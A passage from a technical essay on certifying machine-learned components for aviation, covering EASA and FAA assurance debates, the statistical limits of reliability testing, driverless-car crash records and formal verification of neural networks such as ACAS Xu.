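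In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, called "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they process their inputs. Read strictly, that position would not accept learning assurance as sufficient, because learning assurance tracks the data only up to the training run and then measures the result.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. When the consultation opened, Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. The delay to ED-324 also affects EASA's rulemaking, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA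 worried the standard might not be ready in time to support its rules.

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also extends to advanced automation (Level 3), where a person may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning changes the chain of evidence because the model practises in an environment the developer supplies, so there is no fixed set of labelled examples to count. EUROCAE does not expect to finish its analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning until June 2027.

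An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that Issue 03 calls the two statements of operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability. The post also says EASA aims to bound and manage uncertainty, since nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. "Proxy" seems a fair word because, if the runway finder fails at dusk in rain, an investigator can establish that it should have worked in those conditions, but not why it failed.

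### The FAA's objection to process evidence

Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the model that flies. There is good reason for this concern, because a developer who trains twice on the same data from different random starting weights will usually get two different models, and the data records will look equally good for both.

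In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. EASA's objectives include a rough counterpart for each:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Nearest EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | LM-09 |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | LM-10, LM-13 |
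| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the model's output is | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | LM-12 |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | DM-07 |

The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" in a narrower sense than the one that applies to tracing. The altitude network's false alert at 900 feet with the gear down is unintended in the ordinary sense, because no requirement specifies it. But if the network's domain runs from 0 to 2,000 feet, the alert occurs inside the domain, so under the FAA's definition it is an error in the intended behaviour. A developer who looked for unintended behaviour only outside the domain would miss it.

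The committee responds that its standard is already based on performance. SAE International and EUROCAE explain that engineers set performance requirements at system level, and that the objectives become more demanding as the possible harm increases. The committee even equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. EASA adds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

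Another argument for process evidence is that measurements can't be interpreted without it. A miss rate of 1 per cent means little if the test images came from the same approaches as the training images, and people can discover this only from the data records, not by examining the finished model. The FAA's list includes data completeness, which is a property of the data rather than the model.

The two sides therefore ask for many of the same measurements and disagree mostly about how much weight to give the development process. The FAA seems to have the better case. Reviewers can confirm a record of careful work on ordinary software by reading the code, but they cannot check a trained network this way. Good process records therefore justify less confidence in a network, and measurements of the finished model have to make up more of the evidence.

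### Data records and the four jobs of tracing

Data and process records are fairly useful for managing changes. The developer can use them to identify which images, labels and settings differ between two versions of the runway finder, and to return to the old version. But adding 270 dusk images can change every weight, so the developer needs to retest all twelve combinations in the table, not just those at dusk. Comparing the two versions' results cell by cell should reveal any large loss of performance elsewhere.

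To show that every requirement is implemented, a reviewer can follow each operating condition to a data requirement, a set of images and a test result. This exposes any condition that the developer forgot to collect data for. The test result measures how often the model handled the condition on the test images, but it doesn't establish that the model handles the condition as a whole.

Counting combinations of input conditions partly replaces structural coverage as a measure of whether testing is adequate. For the altitude network, dividing the distance into 100-foot bands and separating gear up from gear down shows that the training data have no examples with the gear down beyond 800 feet, where the false alerts begin. Statement and neuron coverage had missed that gap. However, the new measure describes the inputs, not the model, and covers only conditions that somebody thought to list.

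This last limit matters most for unintended function, which is largely unexamined in the records. Suppose the runway lights were on in all 950 images taken at dusk in rain. The network might learn to find the lights and ignore the runway. Every image could have the right label, every cell could be full, and the test results could be excellent because the lights are on in the test images too. If runway lighting was not among the listed conditions, no check would flag the problem, and the network could fail at dusk in rain when an airport's lights were out.

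## Statistical evidence from testing and service

In statistical testing, engineers run the finished model on inputs drawn at random from its conditions of use, count the errors and calculate how high the true error rate could still be. They don't need to know what any weight is for, so the method suits a trained network as well as traced code. It can also reveal faults that checks on the data miss. For example, a network that detects the runway lights instead of the runway can pass every check on its data, but it will still fail if engineers test it on enough real approaches, because some will be to airports whose lights are out. The main obstacle is the amount of testing required.

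### Test length when nothing fails

Suppose a model fails on each input with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that a failure on one does not change the odds on the next. The chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. To claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below p, the engineer needs a run so long that a model with a failure rate of p would get through it with probability α at most. Setting e^(−np) equal to α gives the length:

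```
n = ln(1/α) / p
```

For a failure rate of one in 100,000 at 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so the test needs about 300,000 trials. For one in a billion at 99 per cent, ln(100) is about 4.6, so the test needs about 4.6 billion trials. Both figures assume no failures. With one failure, the first test needs about 474,000 trials instead of 300,000.

Treating each flight hour as one trial gives a test length for each of the FAA's failure categories. The last column assumes 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

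| Failure category | Allowed probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Testing alone could therefore support a claim about a major failure (level C), but hardly anything above that level. EASA also caps learned components at level C, although it does not base the cap on this calculation.

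### Hoeffding's inequality and *Bounding the Black Box*

Hoeffding's inequality is a more general bound on how far an average of independent results, each between 0 and 1, is likely to be from the true average. For a test with no failures, it requires this many trials:

```
n = ln(1/α) / (2p²)
```

Because p is squared, showing a failure probability of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials, 500 million times as many as the first formula requires. At a million trials a second, the test would last about 73,000 years. The inequality requires so many trials because it has to hold even for results split evenly between 0 and 1, which vary far more than results that are almost always 0. An engineer who only counts passes and failures can use the first formula instead.

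Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose an aviation-style certificate for learned systems. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or scratches on a lens, and the developer would show by sampling that the model stays within the limit. They mention a target of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence and write that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance using Hoeffding's inequality. But they do not calculate it, and their case study of a car's emergency braking camera contains no measured results.

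The RoMA tool estimates small probabilities by extrapolation. For each image, it makes many disturbed copies and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer on each copy. It fits a normal curve to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the tail of the curve to estimate how often the network would give a wrong answer. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a value six standard deviations above the mean, but a thousand copies will rarely include a value beyond four. The statistical test for normality can therefore check the middle of the curve but not the tail used for the estimate.

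Levy and Perl report close agreement between RoMA and exact counting. In one comparison, on text with typing errors, RoMA estimated 94.44 per cent and the exact figure was 94.61 per cent. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the gap is more than a million times as large as the proposed target. The procedure also starts from images that the network classified correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians that the network misses even in undisturbed images. RoMA also estimates a probability per disturbed image, while the target is a probability per hour. The method might help a developer compare two models or find a weak spot, but it can't establish a rate of one in a billion.

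### The 1993 arguments

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot demonstrate such rates, however good the statistical analysis. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

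Butler and Finelli then examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future reliability from how its failure rate falls as testers remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 by the sixth bug removed. They extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written versions together does not avoid the problem, because showing that they rarely fail together takes as much testing.

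They found an exception for systems that run very slowly but can be tested very quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. The exception doesn't apply to flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run without failure can conclude only that it has an even chance of running for the same time again. To give the system an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see it do so for a billion hours.

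Prior belief in a system's reliability helps less than one might hope. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers have seen 1,000 failure-free hours. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who gives the system a 50 per cent chance after the test must have given it about 46 per cent before, so the test added little confidence.

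Littlewood and Strigini also considered the developer's record. If a development method has succeeded on all of its previous n projects, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12. Combining such a record with testing gives more confidence than either alone, but they judged the improvement too small to reach the required rates.

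Neither paper discusses learned models, but both treat software as something with inputs and outputs, so their arguments apply unchanged to a neural network. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) is a retrospective by the same two researchers, who found their basic message still valid. They wrote that the numerical limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and rejected the idea that they had set a fixed one. They also noted that faster computers now allow very long simulated tests, which shifts the doubt to whether the simulator and the program that judges each output can be trusted.

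Judging the output of learned perception is a serious problem because there is usually no reference program, so people have to supply the right answers. If people mislabel one image in 10,000 and the model errs on one in 100,000, the test will have ten times as many wrong labels as model errors. Engineers can recheck every image on which the label and the model disagree, but they will not find images that both got wrong in the same way.

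### Conservative Bayesian inference

The main reply to these arguments is to combine testing with other evidence more strictly. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor states how probable each failure rate seems before the test (the prior) and updates those probabilities with the results. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate meets the target". The assessor then reports the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with that statement would give.

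*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to fatal crashes of driverless cars. American drivers had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. In the paper's example, a company aims to be 100 times safer, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that it has succeeded. The paper calculates how many miles the cars must drive without a fatality before the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

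The least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at the company's target and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to distinguish from a safe one. The odds are therefore 9 to 1 before the test. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 19/9:

```
n = ln(19/9) / (1.09×10⁻⁸ − 1.09×10⁻¹⁰) = 69 million miles
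```

The ordinary formula gives 275 million miles, so the prior belief reduces the required driving by three quarters. If the assessor is only 10 per cent confident at the start, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, which is more than if no prior were used.

For a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system, the same calculation with 90 per cent prior confidence in a rate 100 times better than required reduces the flight hours needed from 3 billion to about 755 million. The fleet of 100 aircraft would still take about 2,500 years to fly them. A justified prior can therefore make a difficult test feasible, but not a test for a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

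The 90 per cent figure also needs evidence to support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. For the learned component, an assessor would have to rely largely on development and data records, which justify less confidence than a review of traced code.

Failures can greatly reduce confidence in a system. A monitor that decides whether a car should brake can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares an assessor who knows only that one failure occurred with an assessor who also knows its type. The first can regain 95 per cent confidence after enough further driving. The second may never regain it, because the least favourable prior in this case assumes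 that a good monitor never makes that type of mistake. Under that prior, one such mistake proves that the monitor is not good.

The second assessor can recover given evidence that even good monitors occasionally make each type of mistake. In one example, recovery took about a thousand times as many failure-free decisions as the number calculated from the vaguer log. So a calculation that is conservative for its data can still be too optimistic if the log omits something important.

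### From video frames to flight hours

All these calculations require independent trials, but video frames are not independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second collects 300,000 in less than three hours. If each approach lasts three minutes, those frames come from only 56 approaches. The frames in one approach share the same airport, weather and light, so the model may well get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. If each approach counts as one trial, 56 without a failure show only that the model fails on fewer than about 5 per cent of approaches. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 would take 300,000 approaches without a failure.

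Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how conservative confidence changes with each failure-free test when an assessor is not sure that the tests are independent. At first, confidence rises almost as it would with independent tests, but later it reaches a maximum and then falls towards zero. A mediocre system might also produce a very long run of successes during a long stretch of easy conditions, and an assessor who can't rule out that explanation eventually gains nothing from more of the same testing.

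Engineers must also convert errors per image into failures per hour. Butler and Finelli's target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input when the system handles ten inputs a second. If the runway finder processes 30 frames a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong, it gets about one frame wrong an hour. If the wrong frames are scattered, the display can smooth them out by averaging over neighbouring frames. If they come in runs of 30, the pilot loses the runway for a second about once every 28 hours. Both cases have the same error rate per frame, so a developer has to measure how long the errors last and find out how long an error must last to be dangerous. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their car examples lack a calibrated link between errors per decision and risk on the road.

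The test inputs must also occur in the same proportions as in service. The runway finder's overall miss rate of about 1.2 per cent is based on 2 per cent of approaches taking place at dusk in rain. If a winter timetable raises that share to 10 per cent, the overall miss rate rises to 1.9 per cent even though the model is unchanged. A developer who has separate miss rates for each condition can recalculate the overall rate for a new timetable or route without testing again.

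### Separate estimates for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a method for keeping such separate rates up to date. The method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and counts successes and failures in each. The estimated success rate is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). An uncertainty score, 2/(trials + 2), starts at 1 and shrinks as results accumulate. If the system assigns a probability of 80 per cent to one situation and 20 per cent to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's. Developers can collect results before anyone depends on the component by running it in shadow mode, in which its outputs do not affect the vehicle.

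In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates settled close to the true values after 5,000 cycles. The researchers then trained the YOLOv12 object detector on a public collection of 100,000 driving images and counted the people it found in the 10,000 validation images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
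| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure gives almost no information about performance in fog, despite its apparent precision. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates into an overall rate, they again got 65.3 per cent, but with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. They conclude that the fog result makes it necessary to collect more data or restrict use. The result may already justify a stronger conclusion. If the 22 people in fog were independent trials, the true rate there would very probably be below 45 per cent. But several of them may have appeared in the same image, so the trials may not have been independent.

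Keeping situations separate makes the test much longer. To show a failure rate below one in 100,000 in each of the runway finder's twelve combinations of light, rain and distance, a developer needs 3.6 million independent trials, instead of 300,000 for all the combinations pooled together. The number of combinations also multiplies with every condition added. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their method counts a missed pedestrian close to the car the same as one far away, gives old results as much weight as new ones, and covers only situations that somebody has listed.

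### Service records of driverless cars

A service record is the same kind of evidence, collected after release. It comes from real operating conditions, but passengers and bystanders are at risk while it accumulates. The best-known calculation of how long this takes is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. As Zhao and colleagues recount, it found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that they match human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

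Fleets have since grown enough to make the comparison practical for crashes more common than fatal ones. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven about 20 million autonomous miles by 2020. According to EVwire, the company's March 2026 update covers more than 220 million miles with no driver and uses human driving on the same surface streets as its benchmark. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions in crashes and the number avoided, so readers can estimate how many crashes occurred and how many the benchmark predicted.

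| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Approximate crashes, actual and predicted | Approximate 95 per cent interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 94% | 47 | 3 and 50 | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 305 | 67 and 372 | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | 155 and 862 | 79% to 85% |

The intervals in the table come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the benchmark as exact, so they are probably somewhat too narrow. Waymo charts its own 95 per cent intervals. The reductions are large even at the lower ends. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' earlier *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types, which helps to show whether a good total hides a bad result for one type.

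Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about 2.4 fatalities in 220 million miles. Even if the fleet had none over that distance, an assessor could be only about 91 per cent confident that its fatality rate was lower than the human one. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that distance takes about 9 million hours. If a particular failure had never occurred in that time, an assessor could claim a rate below about one in 3 million hours, a limit still more than 300 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure on an aircraft.

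The human benchmark also varies by city. In Waymo's figures for one type of airbag crash, the human rate ranges from 0.94 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.00 in Austin. A fleet that moved its cars from Austin to Phoenix could see fewer crashes even if its software didn't improve.

### What an update does to the record

Developers usually update the software while a fleet accumulates miles, so the fleet's record averages over many versions. It is good evidence about the company's past releases as a whole but weaker evidence about the current version.

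Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record can carry over to a new one, using their earlier example of 69 million fatality-free miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident of this, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor's strong prior belief in the old version carries over only in part. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the assessor is not sure that the roads there are equally safe.

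Waymo reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 19 million miles take about five weeks and 170 million about ten months. A company that releases major updates faster than it can drive the test miles would replace each version before it finished testing it.

It is hard to justify the required confidence that a retrained network is no worse than the previous version, because correcting one answer can create errors elsewhere, as it did in the altitude network. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to the period between significant updates. They also describe staged release, in which a developer starts with a small fleet and expands it as the record of safe operation grows, so that fewer people are exposed while confidence is low.

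### Failure rates and assurance levels

A measured failure rate does not fit easily into aviation's rules for software, because DO-178C attaches no failure rate to its software levels. Littlewood and Strigini quote an earlier edition of the standard, which explained that no method of estimating software error rates was trustworthy enough for certification. In their view, authorities therefore require a very low failure probability but accept a method that cannot show it. By 2011 they found people using their arguments to defend this practice, on the ground that nobody can be asked to demonstrate the impossible.

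Other industries ask for statistical evidence more readily. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidance, as drafted in 1991, did not let an operator assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free trials can support that figure at 95 per cent confidence. Any further protection has to come from separate safety mechanisms, so the plant never depends on a claim about software that nobody can test.

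*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases but not all, so standards are unlikely to require such measurement. Developers who do only what the standard requires may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible. Engineers can probably measure the reliability of a learned component of modest criticality.

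There is still no accepted way to convert between measured failure rates and assurance levels. A runway finder with a demonstrated failure rate of one in 100,000 hours does not reach level C on that basis, and a conventional level C program usually has no measured failure rate. EASA asks for numerical bounds on a model's errors, but a bound is useful for certification only once somebody decides what value is good enough for each use. It seems reasonable to require a measurement for learned components that was never required for conventional software, because a network lacks the traced design that reviewers can inspect in a conventional program.

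### Which jobs of tracing statistics can do

Statistics is most useful for judging whether testing is adequate, because structural coverage is of little use for neural networks. The formula for test length gives the number of trials needed to support a particular claim. If the trials are independent and match the conditions of use, a reviewer can use that number to check whether the developer has tested enough.

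Statistical evidence also helps to show that the requirements are implemented, provided that the developer counts failures against each one separately. This gives a failure rate for each requirement, with a confidence level, which tracing does not provide. But a requirement that matters only in rare conditions may be exercised in very few trials, even in a large test.

Statistical testing can put an upper limit on how often an unintended function occurs, but it cannot show whether one exists. The altitude network gives false alerts when the gear is down and the aircraft is more than 810 feet from the selected altitude. If that combination occurs in one in a million trials, a test of 300,000 trials has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. The claim that the network fails less than once in 100,000 trials would still be true. A reviewer who traced the original program to its requirements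 could have found a forgotten line of code however rarely it ran.

Testing provides the least evidence about what a change affects. Engineers can compare two versions on the same inputs, but they cannot tell from the old results which behaviour retraining will leave unchanged. They therefore have to test the new version across the whole range of conditions again, and most of the old record no longer counts as evidence about rare failures.

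## Mathematical proofs about the trained model

A test covers only the inputs that engineers run, so even a long test can miss a rare fault. A neural-network verifier is a program that analyzes every input in a region at once. The engineer gives it the network, a region of inputs (such as gear down and 0 to 600 feet from the selected altitude) and a property of the output (such as no alert). The verifier tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which the property fails. If it runs out of time or its method is too imprecise, it gives no answer.

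Conventional certification already allows proofs. In 2011 RTCA published DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system.

### An interval proof by hand

Take the original altitude network with the gear down, so that `g` is 0. Between 0 and 600 feet, `d` runs from 0 to 6, which limits both neurons and therefore the score:

```
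n1 = 0.9*d + 0.5      lies between 0.5 and 5.9
n2 = 0.8*d + 1.0      lies between 1.0 and 5.8
score <= 5.9 - 0.5*1.0 - 4.05 = 1.35
```

The alert comes on when the score is above zero, so a limit of 1.35 doesn't rule it out. The limit is too high because it combines the largest n1, which occurs at 600 feet, with the smallest n2, which occurs at 0 feet. Splitting the region reduces the error:

| Distance | Highest n1 | Lowest n2 | Upper limit on the score |
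|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 300 feet | 3.2 | 1.0 | −1.35 |
| 300 to 450 feet | 4.55 | 3.4 | −1.20 |
| 450 to 600 feet | 5.9 | 4.6 | −0.45 |

All three limits are negative, so the network gives no false alert at any distance up to 600 feet, including fractions of a foot. If the engineer extends the region to 2,000 feet, the property is false, and the verifier can return 2,000 feet, where the score is 5.95, as a counterexample.

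Better verifiers keep each neuron as a formula in `d` instead of a pair of numbers. The score is then 0.5 × d − 4.05, which is at most −1.05 in the region, and no splitting is necessary. The result is exact because both neurons stay above zero throughout the region. When a neuron is zero for some inputs and positive for others, the verifier has to approximate it or treat the two cases separately. Three hundred such neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so a useful verifier must rule out most of them without examining each one.

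### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses measurements such as the distance and direction of another aircraft to choose one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers calculated the advisories in advance and stored them in large tables. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) recounts that researchers then compressed a two-gigabyte table into 45 neural networks that take up 2.4 megabytes.

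These networks became the original test case for verification. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier that could handle networks of this size, 300 neurons each, which is about ten times as many as earlier tools could manage. They checked ten properties. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

Researchers still use the same properties in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

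Ten properties cover only a small part of what the system must do. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks gave the right advisory in 92 to 99 per cent of the situations that need no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that need a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between versions of the tables, since the networks date from an early prototype. But *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the network and the moving aircraft together, working backwards from unsafe situations, and concluded that using networks in place of the early prototype's tables is unsafe.

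### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, up from eight teams and 25 benchmarks the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool called α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on six benchmarks show what makes a problem hard:

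| Task | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small images, vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small images, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
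| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

For the image tasks, the property is that slightly changing some or all of the pixels does not change the network's answer. The tool proved all 18 properties for VGG16, which has more parameters than the 100 million that Cima and colleagues estimated for an aircraft's object detector. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. However, the tool left 77 problems unsolved on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16. The type of network and the size of the permitted change therefore matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

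Accuracy and the share of images with proofs both fall quickly when networks must withstand larger changes. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to make proofs easier. When each colour value could change by 2 steps out of 255, one such network classified 84 per cent of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove 66 per cent both correct and stable. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. A runway finder that was right only 57 per cent of the time would be useless, even if many of its answers came with proofs.

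Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had used an AI coding tool to write it in two months. Some false proofs probably go unnoticed. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That benchmark's makers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to detect, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The organisers eventually want verifiers to write out proofs that a separate program can check.

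Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds at every step. A developer can guard against this by proving a margin larger than the rounding error. In the altitude example, the score stays at least 0.45 below the alert threshold, far more than rounding could account for. If the developer stores the weights with fewer digits to suit the aircraft's hardware, they have to rerun the proof on the converted network.

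### The ForMuLA project

EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on an aviation product in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. The network estimates how much useful life remains in a mechanical bearing, and maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. Collins had already supplied three such networks to the 2022 competition, with three kinds of property:

- Stability: the estimate stays within set limits when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent.
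- Monotonicity: the estimate responds in the expected direction to a steady shift of 5 to 20 per cent in the measurements.
- If-then rules: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 of these problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

A requirement such as stability should hold for every possible input, but proving that directly is difficult. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) therefore proved it in a small region around each point in the test set. They left for future work how closely these local proofs approximate the full requirement. Until that is known, assurance about inputs between the regions depends on how well the test data represent the whole domain.

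EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its learning-assurance objectives, but that the tools need further development for larger models. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) count EASA's guidance among documents that advocate formal methods as a means of compliance. The ForMuLA report does not recommend a particular method or tool, so an applicant would still have to agree on one with the authority.

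### Proofs against a complete reference

The four-line altitude program is a complete reference for the network. Comparing the program and the network at every whole foot could not rule out errors at the altitudes in between. A verifier can prove that the two agree everywhere from 0 to 2,000 feet, except between 300 and 310 feet with the gear up and above 810 feet with the gear down. The developer could then store the right answers for those two ranges and use the network for everything else.

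Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified, open-source collision avoidance systems. Their networks reproduce at least 97 per cent of the original tables, and a smaller table holds the exceptions. The combined system is almost a thousand times smaller than the original for horizontal advisories and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. It gives the original advisory at every grid point in the original tables.

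They established this by running the network at every grid point, which does not cover the values in between. An earlier study that they describe used verifiers to check 304,000 boxes, each a continuous region, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to conflict. If the aircraft's computer rounds every measurement to the nearest grid point, checking the grid points is enough, because the network never receives any other input.

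Proving that the model agrees with a reference provides much of what tracing would have. A reviewer can compare the reference with the requirements, and wherever the model departs from the reference, the difference is either within a proved limit or in the list of exceptions. The reviewer therefore doesn't need to explain the model's weights. Mistakes in the reference do carry over to the model, however, and for ACAS Xu an optimisation program produced the reference, rather than engineers writing it line by line.

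Proofs can also carry evidence over from one version of a network to the next, which testing alone cannot do as cleanly. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression* (2022) bounds how far two networks' outputs can differ, and uses that bound to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks by way of smaller ones. A developer could compare a network before and after retraining in the same way. With the gear down at up to 600 feet, retraining raised the altitude network's score by at most 0.62. The old score was never above −1.05 there, so the new score is never above −0.43, and the new version gives no false alert either.

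On this basis, Cofer proposed that authorities could accept simple networks, with a few numerical inputs of known range, even at level A. EASA's cap at level C has no such exception. A network may also not be necessary at all. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables by merging their repeated parts, which preserves every advisory exactly and removes the need to prove anything about a network.

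### Perception has no written specification

To prove that a network reports a runway whenever the image shows one, an engineer would have to define "shows a runway" as a condition on pixel values. Nobody can write that condition. What engineers can write down is stability around a particular image. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, sets out the general form:

```
for every z in the region around x:   l(x) <= f(z) <= u(x)
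```

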